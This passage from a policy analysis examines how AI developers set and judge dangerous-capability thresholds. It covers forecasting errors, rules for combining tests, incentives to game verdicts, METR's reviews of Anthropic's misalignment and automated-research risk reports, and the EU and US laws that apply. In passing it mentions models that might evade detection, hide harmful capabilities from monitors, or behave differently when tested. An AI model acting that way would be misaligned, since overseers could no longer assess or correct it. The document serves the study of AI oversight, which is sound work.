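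Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do on the virology test and overestimated uplift, meaning how much AI would help people in the laboratory. Epoch AI cited the first study as evidence that experts underestimate uplift, but the virology test measures what a model knows when it works alone.

The two panels' estimates of overall risk also suggest that passing the test alarmed people less than the first panel expected. In the first study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI then did so. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked their panel about a similar disaster in 2028, the median answer was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after people learned the trial's result. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the panels had different members and the second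 also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Some forecasters may also have expected new safeguards to offset the danger.

Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of future trials with the same tasks and number of people but newer models. The median forecast for the group with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are unusually good tests because their measure is fixed. But 7% of 77 people is about five and 11% is about eight, so the organisers would need a much larger trial to tell which forecast was closer.

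AI Futures Project's survey *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also covers uplift, alongside benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion.

### Errors about speed and changed questions

The forecasts differ most in whether anyone judged the outcome by the measure that the forecaster had in mind:

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Judged by the same measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: next model may require ASL-3 | Early 2025 | ASL-3 applied in May 2025, need undetermined | Only if failing to rule out the need counts |
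| OpenAI: upcoming models will reach High in biology | June 2025 | Treated as High in July 2025 | Same framework, but no finding |
| Survey: 30% chance of a High CBRN rating in 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Resolved yes | No, OpenAI had changed the scale |
| Survey: 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | 82% | Yes |
| Experts: AI matches top virology team after 2030 | Before April 2025 | Matched by April 2025 | Yes |
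| Panel: 27% of novices with AI complete the tasks | 2025 | 5.2% | Yes |

Models improved on the virology test and Cybench faster than people had forecast. The tests themselves stayed the same. More recent data and correct starting scores can reduce such forecasting errors.

The forecast of the laboratory trial was also checked against the same measure it predicted, but here the forecasters misjudged how much a capable model helps a beginner. Better projections of benchmark scores would not have prevented this mistake. More trials might prevent similar ones by giving forecasters past results to start from.

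The 30% forecast for CBRN may have been off both because forecasters misjudged the speed of progress and because the question changed, and nobody can separate the two effects. Under its 2023 scale, OpenAI would have had to rate ChatGPT agent medium or high, and its doubts about the evidence could have led to either rating. The same difficulty affects OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra, in which the company said only that it could not rule out a threshold crossing.

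When developers take a precaution, they could make such forecasts scorable by publishing their own probability that the model has crossed the threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI could reasonably have treated ChatGPT agent as High whether it thought the chance was 20% or 80%. People who had forecast a crossing would have learned much more from OpenAI's probability than from the precaution alone.

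## How differing definitions cause errors and leave room for gaming

Two groups in a company can agree about all the evidence on a model and still disagree about whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose both think there is a 30% probability that it has. One group applies a rule-out standard and tolerates at most a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model, so it treats the model as over the threshold. The other applies a positive-evidence standard that requires a probability of at least 50%, so it concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold.

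Each standard reflects a view about which mistake is worse. Let *M* be the harm from missing a dangerous model and *F* the harm from unnecessary safeguards. If a model has probability *p* of being dangerous, safeguards are justified when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). A company that draws the line at 5% is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that draws it at 50% treats the two as equally bad, which is hard to justify for thresholds that describe thousands of deaths. But the lower line also does harm. Across ten models like this one, companies using the 5% line would on average restrict seven harmless models, along with the researchers and network defenders who use them, while companies using the 50% line would release three dangerous models without the safeguards.

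The two standards can also give very different dates for a crossing. Suppose the odds that the newest model has crossed (the probability that it has, divided by the probability that it hasn't) double every two months. Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, which takes about eight and a half months. If the company announces a crossing at 5%, a forecaster who correctly predicted when the probability would reach 50% will seem to have underestimated the pace of progress.

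*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that a risk is low but cannot make a convincing case that it is high. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

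### Four tests and the rule for combining them

Suppose a developer has four tests, and a high enough score on any of them is a sign of danger. On each test, 80% of models that have crossed the threshold score that high, and so do 20% of models that have not. Suppose also that the tests are independent within each group, meaning that a model's result on one test doesn't help predict its result on another. The table applies four rules to 1,000 models, of which 300 have crossed the threshold.

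| High scores needed | Crossed models caught | Other models flagged | Missed, out of 300 | False alarms, out of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 59% | 0 or 1 | 413 |
| Two of four | 97% | 18% | 8 | 127 |
| Three of four | 82% | 2.7% | 54 | 19 |
| All four | 41% | 0.2% | 177 | 1 |

A model that has crossed the threshold scores low on all four tests with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%, so a developer that acts on any one high score will almost never miss such a model. But a harmless model scores low on all four only 41% of the time, so the same developer raises a false alarm on 59% of harmless models. A company that promises only "holistic judgment", as OpenAI does, could be using any of these rules, or a different one for each model.

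The rule for combining tests also has to fit the standard of evidence. Each high score on these four tests multiplies the odds of a crossing by four, and each low score divides them by four. If the probability was 30% before testing, it is 2.6% after one high score and three low ones, 30% after two of each, and 87% after three high scores and one low one. Under a rule-out standard, where the company must act unless the probability is below 5%, it therefore has to act on two high scores. Under a positive-evidence standard, where it acts only if the probability is above 50%, it can wait for three. A company that announced the 5% standard but waited for three high scores would clear models with two, which it thought were 30% likely to be dangerous.

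In the biology results from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra passed two of four tests on its raw scores and three once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. If OpenAI's tests were as accurate and independent as the invented ones, that recount alone would have raised the probability that Astra had crossed the threshold from 30% to 87%.

### When tests share their mistakes

Models' scores on real tests are correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models, which found an average correlation of 0.73 between pairs of the twelve tests used. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

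Part of this correlation is harmless, because a more capable model should do better on everything. The problem is shared causes of error. Refusals or poor prompting can lower a model's scores on every biology test at once, and book knowledge can raise them all.

Suppose that half the time a shared cause gives all four tests the same result, and that otherwise they are independent. A developer that acts on any one high score misses 10% of the models that have crossed the threshold, instead of the 0.2% it would miss if the tests were always independent. A developer that waits for three high scores raises false alarms for 11% of harmless models, instead of 2.7%. If the tests always agree, four of them provide no more information than one.

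*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effects in medicine, where doctors also choose between acting on any positive result and waiting until all are positive. It also warns about tests given in sequence. If the first test catches 80% of cases and only those go on to a second test that catches 95%, the sequence catches 76% when the tests are independent, and never more than 80%. The same limit applies to Meta and OpenAI, which both begin with inexpensive tests.

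Doctors can at least measure such errors, because a biopsy or the later course of a disease often reveals who was ill. Even so, *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that manufacturers typically don't report how the results of different tests depend on each other. AI developers have no equivalent way to confirm which past models really crossed a biological threshold, so nobody can check whether a test catches 80% of them or 40%.

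A model's failure on a test of one route through a stage of an attack is weak evidence that the stage would stop an attacker, who may have another route. Some developers might still require high scores on every test because an attacker has to complete every stage. Anterola and colleagues use this reasoning in their risk model, where they multiply the chances of success at each stage, but they also show that it goes wrong when a stage has more than one route. If five stages each have a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 3.1% chance. A second, equally good route through one stage raises the chance at that stage to 75% and the total to 4.7%.

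### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how developers miss threshold crossings or find them late. It places danger on a single scale. In its examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Testers estimate an AI model's danger from the highest level that any test detects. If the tests have a constant detection rate *k*, the chance of missing a model that is a distance *d* past the threshold is e^(−*kd*).

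With a detection rate of 0.5, testers miss 61% of models one unit past the threshold and 8% of those five units past it. With a rate of 2, they miss 14% at one unit. In the paper's simulations, which assume that danger grows by one unit per time step, raising the rate from 0.5 to 2 cuts the average delay before detection from 1.5 steps to 0.5.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that the developer has few tests for danger above level 6. In that case, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from just under 10% to about 40%. Yet the average delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average includes only crossings that testers eventually detect. A company that judged its testing by how quickly it had found past crossings could therefore seem to improve while missing more of them.

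If the developer also raises the threshold to a level that few of its tests cover, it misses the crossing more than 80% of the time, even with the stronger tests. Anthropic took a similar risk in February 2026, when it removed its lower automated-research threshold and kept a higher one for which it has published no direct test.

Competition makes this pattern more likely. In one of the paper's scenarios, companies invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for quick releases grow. The early tests work well at first, so the danger seems well understood until models outgrow the tests. The paper recommends dividing the testing budget between tests near the level of current models and tests for more severe dangers.

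The model leaves out false alarms, so a developer loses nothing by acting on any single high score. In the four-test example, that policy flags 59% of harmless models. Bova and colleagues also concluded that they could not yet work out detection rates from real tests by METR and by Apollo Research, another evaluation group. Their results show which mistakes make delays longer, but not how late any actual company will be.

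For the automated-research threshold, the delay also depends on how easily a change of pace can be detected. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of general capability. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and the top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other. If the pace doubled, new models would take more than four months to rise 0.2 units above the old trend. Their method could detect sudden accelerations, but it also produced many false alarms on synthetic data.

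### Seven choices between an estimate and a verdict

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on a capability threshold while they design a test, to avoid debating it during the evaluation. Developers still leave many choices open until they have seen results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) lists 29 such choices in an experiment on how models behave under different test conditions. Varying only nine of them produced 384 ways to analyse the same data. Even a small choice, such as the question format, can change scores considerably. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, models scored 9 points higher on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended versions of the same questions.

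Suppose a model has crossed a threshold and each version of a test has an 80% chance of showing it. A developer that runs one version wrongly clears the model 20% of the time. A developer that runs four independent versions and reports only the lowest score wrongly clears it 59% of the time. The error rate is the same if the developer requires high scores on all four versions before judging that the model has crossed the threshold. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers can search through models, prompts and settings "intentionally or inadvertently" until they get the result they want.

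Seven choices matter most in judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In each case, an honest mistake, deliberate gaming and excessive caution can look much the same to outsiders, and different records would help tell them apart.

| Choice | Honest error | Gaming | Over-caution | Telling record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy test | Experts choose a skill that is not the real obstacle | Staff drop a test after a high score and adopt one the model fails | Staff treat progress on a loosely related skill as danger | Dated reasons for each change; both tests' results for the same model |
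| Passing score | Too few experts took the test to set a reliable line | Staff move the line after seeing the score | The line is so low that harmless older models pass | Date of the line and of the first score; older models' scores |
| Elicitation effort | Testers miss a method that users find later | Testers stop while the score is still low | Testers give the model resources no attacker would have | Planned and actual hours, tools and spending |
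| Model version | Later training adds an ability | Testers choose a weaker or more reluctant version | Staff count every refusal as a hidden ability | Exact version tested; a repeat test on the final one |
| Combination rule | Staff treat related tests as independent | The committee picks a rule after seeing the scores | One stray high score decides the verdict | The rule, written beforehand; every test result |
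| Timing | A model improves between tests | Managers test just before an upgrade or delay a verdict until after a launch | Managers declare a crossing from a forecast alone | Planned test dates; dates of alerts, upgrades and verdicts |
| Wording | People read "meaningful" differently | The company narrows a threshold as a model approaches it | The committee reads a threshold more broadly than its authors meant | Verdicts on the same model under both wordings |

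Recent cases show how hard it is, without the records, to tell a justified change to a test from one made to avoid an unwelcome verdict. Google DeepMind had good reason to give Gemini 3 Pro harder cybersecurity tests in 2025, but a company trying to avoid such a verdict could have done the same. Anthropic made "high concern" harder to reach on its DNA-ordering test between July and September 2026, and that change could also have served this purpose.

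A good-faith difference in elicitation could explain why OpenAI and Irregular disagreed in September 2026 about whether Astra could break into hardened targets. That month, Anthropic also disclosed that most of its experts had tested an earlier, possibly weaker version of Claude Mythos 5.1. A company trying to hide a dangerous ability would be very unlikely to disclose this.

The timing of evidence and the wording of thresholds can matter as much. OpenAI published its evidence on agents' research work three days after its September 2026 verdict on self-improvement. Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological weapons weeks before its close judgment on Mythos 5 in June 2026. Test dates and internal drafts could show whether either company already knew what its verdict would be.

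Passing scores are especially hard to apply when a result falls just short. Anterola and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's biology trials, people using Claude Opus 4 did 1.82 times as well as the comparison group, and those using Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well. Anthropic had registered a passing score of 2 in advance and gave no confidence intervals. If the true uplift was 2.1 and the trial had a standard error of 0.3, the measured uplift would fall below 2 more than a third of the time. Two near misses are too few to show whether the results were gamed, which would require many such trials to see whether results cluster just below the passing score.

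*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that researchers may run three trials and publish only the one that found an effect. A developer that wants its model to stay below a threshold benefits instead from finding no effect, and a trial with too few people will often miss a real one. To judge the result, outsiders would need to know how many trials the company ran and how large an effect each could have detected.

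The direction of errors can also help distinguish cheating from honest mistakes. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either verdict, all seven choices would favour "not crossed" by chance less than 1% of the time. But poor elicitation nearly always lowers a score, even when it is an honest mistake, so careless testing could produce the same pattern as cheating. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

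Honest people can bias a verdict through the way they check it. In February 2026, Anthropic rechecked only the survey answers that suggested Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold, so the check could lower the number of such answers but not raise it. Bova and colleagues describe a more general version, in which staff facing a deadline dismiss early warnings as false alarms and then try to justify the dismissal, and may even design new tests to do so.

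Most of the records in the table would take little effort to keep. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes that researchers fix the exact model, settings and prompts beforehand, disclose their pilot tests, and separate planned analyses from those they thought of later. Bova and colleagues suggest that testers also write down which results they would expect if their current estimate of the danger were right, and which if it were too low. A developer could still change a flawed test halfway through, but everyone would know that the developer had made the change after seeing the scores.

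### What a developer gains or loses from a verdict

Under Anthropic's current policy, a finding that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold can bring additional obligations. Anthropic calls such a model "highly capable". If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and withholds information that outsiders would need to judge the company's conclusions, Anthropic must have at least one external party review the full report and publish its comments.

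The finding can also trigger two commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it must delay its own work as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument about its own model, Anthropic must match their safety or delay until it does.

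Anthropic decides for itself whether a model is highly capable. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision, and they would also have to deal with the consequences if the model had crossed the threshold, so they have a reason to prefer finding that it has not.

That reason is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic can avoid the mandatory review by publishing more, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The commitments about competitors apply only when Anthropic has strong evidence about other companies, which it will often lack. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report and can object to its conclusions.

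Williams and Freund explain that the earlier policy gave Anthropic a much stronger reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because a crossing could have forced it to pause development. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote that he had seen "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He expected a declaration at the higher levels to greatly damage the company and do the public little good. He also wrote that he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

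His account of the pressure deserves more weight than his assurance about the results. He worked on these decisions, and admitting that the company's rules were distorting its risk assessments makes the company look bad. His assurance is less reliable because people under pressure are poor judges of whether they gave in to it. However, he was arguing for a looser policy, which gave him a reason to stress the pressure.

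Competition also pushes companies to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can release a model quickly and still say that its safety commitments are similar to everyone else's. Stricter companies then come under pressure to loosen their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies separate the people who assess models from the people who develop them, but both groups still answer to executives who want to release the model.

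Announcing that a model has crossed a high threshold can also be good publicity. Customers may take "Critical" as proof that the model is the most powerful one available, and a government may take it as a reason to work closely with the company. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and released it two days later, so the announcement advertised the model's power without keeping it off the market for long. A company can sometimes get such publicity without declaring that a threshold has been crossed, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it announced its "automated research intern".

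Which incentive is stronger probably depends on what the company must do after a crossing. If it has already built the safeguards, as OpenAI and Anthropic have for their lower biological thresholds, a crossing requires little extra work and may bring some credit for caution. If a crossing would mean a long pause or years of security work, the company has much more to lose. Based on incentives alone, we would expect companies to readily declare lower thresholds crossed and resist declaring higher ones. What OpenAI and Anthropic have declared in biology fits this pattern, but honest companies would have done the same, because higher thresholds are harder to reach.

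### Whether anyone has gamed a verdict

No published policy, system card or outside analysis discussed so far shows that a developer deliberately manipulated a verdict. Karnofsky's account comes closest, but it describes pressure rather than manipulation. Companies have changed their rules at convenient moments, as Anthropic did with its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, but the timing alone does not show whether they would have made the same changes anyway.

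Some decisions went against the companies' apparent interests. OpenAI made its Critical cybersecurity threshold easier to cross in 2025 and applied burdensome controls to Astra in August 2026 before reaching a verdict. When it began to doubt Astra's perfect score on a hacking test, it built a new version of the test instead of dismissing the result. These decisions are hard to explain if OpenAI was trying to avoid a Critical verdict, but they do not rule out that it wanted one for the publicity.

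Direct evidence of gaming would probably have to come from inside a company. It might be a message asking testers to stop before a score crossed the threshold, unpublished runs with higher scores than the reported one, or a draft threshold that someone rewrote after learning that a model had crossed it. Developers publish very little such material, so its absence is only weak evidence against gaming.

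## Outside reviewers and legal requirements

Someone with access to a company's internal records could check whether the company used the same working definition for its estimates and its later judgments. METR has had some such access at Anthropic since 2025. It has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but it has also found the company's evidence too weak to establish this.

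### When reviewers accept the verdict but not the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used eight claims to argue that Claude Mythos 5 and another model were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The first was that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others were that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm.

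In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on METR's behalf that the risk was probably low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

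When a reviewer accepts a company's verdict for reasons other than the company's, the public learns something about the current models but gets little reason to trust the next verdict. Suppose 19 of every 20 models pose little risk. A company that always answers "low" will be right 19 times, and a good reviewer will agree with it 19 times, but the company will never catch the dangerous model. METR's agreement also depends on the claim that the models' capabilities are limited, which will be the first claim to weaken as models improve. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had also relied partly on limited capabilities.

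In May 2026, METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about automated research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. By May, METR had two pieces of evidence that Anthropic lacked when it first reached its verdict: the results of METR's own tests of the model, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in a major field.

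METR thought Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, about 6% of the survey, as a "no". More importantly, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on passages missing from the public version of an earlier report and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, so an ordinary reader could not have done the same check.

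### A verdict that METR doubts

In November, METR questioned one of Anthropic's conclusions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

The disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It told METR that its central estimate was just below two and more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

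When an estimate is that close to the threshold, the conclusion depends on the standard of evidence. If the estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 and is as likely to be too high as too low, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above two. A company using a positive-evidence standard could still say that it had not crossed the threshold. A company that tolerated only a 5% chance of missing a crossing could say this only if the estimate were about 1.5 or lower.

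The two organisations may also have measured different things. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) described as twice as fast as the year before. But since July, Anthropic's threshold has required twice the company's fastest past rate, so progress could double from one year to the next without meeting it.

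### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

For the October review of misalignment, METR saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither. That month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced terms that give METR staff "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can no longer veto their reports (also reported in Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require redactions.

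METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

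In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, so an assessment delayed by two weeks could not have influenced the release.

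Evaluators at both companies can criticise a verdict, but the companies still set the thresholds and make the decisions. Anthropic therefore did not have to declare that the July models had crossed the threshold, despite METR's doubts about them.

A month before Anthropic announced the new terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but those supervisors work for public authorities that can give a bank orders.

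METR lacks this power, as Gyges says. But in October it published serious criticism that Anthropic could have vetoed, which is some evidence that the relationship has not silenced METR. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate.

Using the same evaluator at several companies would make verdicts on their models easier to compare. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate without permission. An evaluator with this access could apply one definition of a dangerous capability to all four companies' models, but its mistakes could also affect all four assessments.

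### How independent ratings judge the thresholds

Other outsiders rate the companies' policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. A policy combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies gave a number for how much risk they would accept or specified a capability threshold at which they would pause development.

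A stated risk tolerance would make a company's verdicts easier to check, because it would help show how likely a threshold crossing must be before the company applies safeguards. But these ratings mostly measure what companies have written down. A company could define its thresholds precisely, get a high rating, and still test a model under different conditions in March and June.

### What the laws require

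The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined.

Under the Code, companies define "systemic risk tiers", which are much like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must be above the model's current level. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail.

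The Code also requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. This requirement is far more specific than anything in the four developers' own policies. But the company gives its full framework to the EU's AI Office and needs to publish at most a summary, so the public may never see the estimate.

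California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a developer can still replace a strict threshold with a lenient one if it explains why. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

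New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the Act close to California's law.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one not yet reached | Company describes its own | Close to California's rule |
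| Safety margin | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Estimate of the next crossing | Required, with reasons | Not required | Not required |
| Scoring of earlier estimates | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Who decides on a crossing | The company | The company | The company |

None of the three requires a developer to compare its earlier estimate with its later judgment that a model has crossed the threshold. The Code comes closest, because it lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what a safety margin should take into account. A company whose models had always crossed thresholds earlier than it estimated should therefore leave a wider margin. That would work only if the company kept its old estimates and defined a crossing the same way each time.

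### OpenAI's legal version of its thresholds

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's requirements and as its public summary for the EU. The framework divides cybersecurity and weapons risks into three tiers. The top cybersecurity tier has nearly the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, which Astra reached in September 2026. The Code requires a tier that the model has not reached. The May version of the governance framework has no higher tier, so OpenAI would have to add one for Astra.

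OpenAI's only example of a safety margin is its occasional use of a rule-out standard, which sets no distance between a warning and real danger. The public document also doesn't estimate when OpenAI will reach another tier, so outsiders have no forecast to check for accuracy. OpenAI may have given the AI Office an estimate in the full version.

Elsewhere, the legal version differs from the Preparedness Framework in what it covers. It places self-improvement under "loss of control", where a model reaches the middle tier only if it works at an expert level and can reliably evade detection. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the Framework's High threshold for self-improvement in November, but that threshold does not require the ability to evade detection, so the model would not automatically belong in the middle tier.

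OpenAI has not yet defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires companies to have them. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, whose success depends heavily on how people run them, but it leaves the company with no threshold to estimate in advance or to judge a model against. The Code also normally requires independent outside evaluation, while OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input.

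These differences matter because California requires OpenAI to follow the framework it designates, and OpenAI designated the governance framework. That framework covers internal use in only some cases, so the controls on Astra in August 2026, before its release, came mainly from OpenAI's voluntary policy.

Anthropic also has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who complained that the framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defended the separation as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a company that could be fined for breaking any voluntary promise would probably promise less. But the separation also means that regulators will find the strictest thresholds the hardest to enforce.

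### Registering tests before training ends

A developer could register its tests before it finishes training a model, recording the passing scores, the test conditions and the rule for combining results. It would base its advance estimate on the same record. An embedded evaluator could keep the record and publish it after the verdict.

Medicine offers some evidence that registering studies in advance changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before registration became standard in 2000, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 did. Other changes may have contributed, but researchers who had to name their main outcome in advance could no longer choose a more favourable one later. AI developers, by contrast,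 are usually tempted to find no effect.

Registering automated tests would take little staff time. Publishing the questions could help attackers and spoil the tests, but a developer can avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone altered the file, the code would almost certainly change. The developer would also need permission to replace outdated tests.

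A company might register passing scores that its model is unlikely to reach. An outside evaluator could challenge those scores before anyone knew the results, when the company would find it harder to dismiss the challenge as hindsight. "Before training ends" is a vague deadline, because companies keep improving models after the main training run. Requiring registration before the first full assessment of each version would be clearer.

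### Publishing estimates that outsiders can score

The EU Code already requires developers to produce estimates, so publishing them would take little extra work. A useful estimate might give a 60% probability that the company will determine by 30 June that one of its models has reached a named threshold. It would also specify whether a determination made as a precaution counts.

One forecast would reveal very little about a company's skill. Suppose a company makes ten independent forecasts and gives each a probability of 80%. If those probabilities are accurate, it has about a 68% chance of getting at least eight right. A company that is right only half the time has about a 5% chance. Requiring eight correct forecasts would therefore catch most badly overconfident companies, but it would also fail about a third of the accurate ones. Real forecasts would be less informative because one strong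 model can cross several thresholds at once, so the outcomes may not be independent.

Publication could also harm the company. Competitors would learn how fast it expects its models to improve, and shareholders might sue over a forecast that proved wrong. Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October, has more reason to worry about this than it did a year ago. Companies could reduce both problems by giving the estimate to the AI Office first and publishing it after the verdict on whether the model crossed the threshold.

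Scoring forecasts may also tempt executives who are proud of their company's record to adjust a close verdict to match the forecast. The people who make the forecasts should therefore have no say in the verdict.

### Giving the verdict to a separate body

A separate body could remove the conflict of interest that arises when the executives who want to release a model also judge how dangerous it is. It could also apply the same threshold to every company. The EU has part of such a system. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models, appoint independent experts to do so and, if necessary, restrict or recall a model. But these powers are for investigating possible breaches and serious risks, not for routinely judging whether each new model has crossed a company's thresholds.

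This would be the most expensive of the three remedies. The body would need skilled staff, secure access to unreleased models and enough computing power to test them. It would also have to work quickly or it would delay every release. METR had only six people at Anthropic, and evaluating one aspect of its research left both organisations uncertain. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but rarely notice the benefits lost when they held back a model.

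Companies disagree with their critics about how much power such a body should have. Calvin objected that a draft bill from Anthropic would create an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better but did not concede Calvin's broader criticism.

A less demanding arrangement would let the company keep the final decision but require an embedded evaluator to publish its own verdict before release, using the tests and passing scores the company had registered. If the two disagreed, the company would apply the stronger safeguards until they resolved the disagreement. Some harmless models would be restricted for a few weeks, and companies would complain about the delay with some justification. Under this rule, METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models, which were published almost four months later,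 would have had practical consequences at the time.
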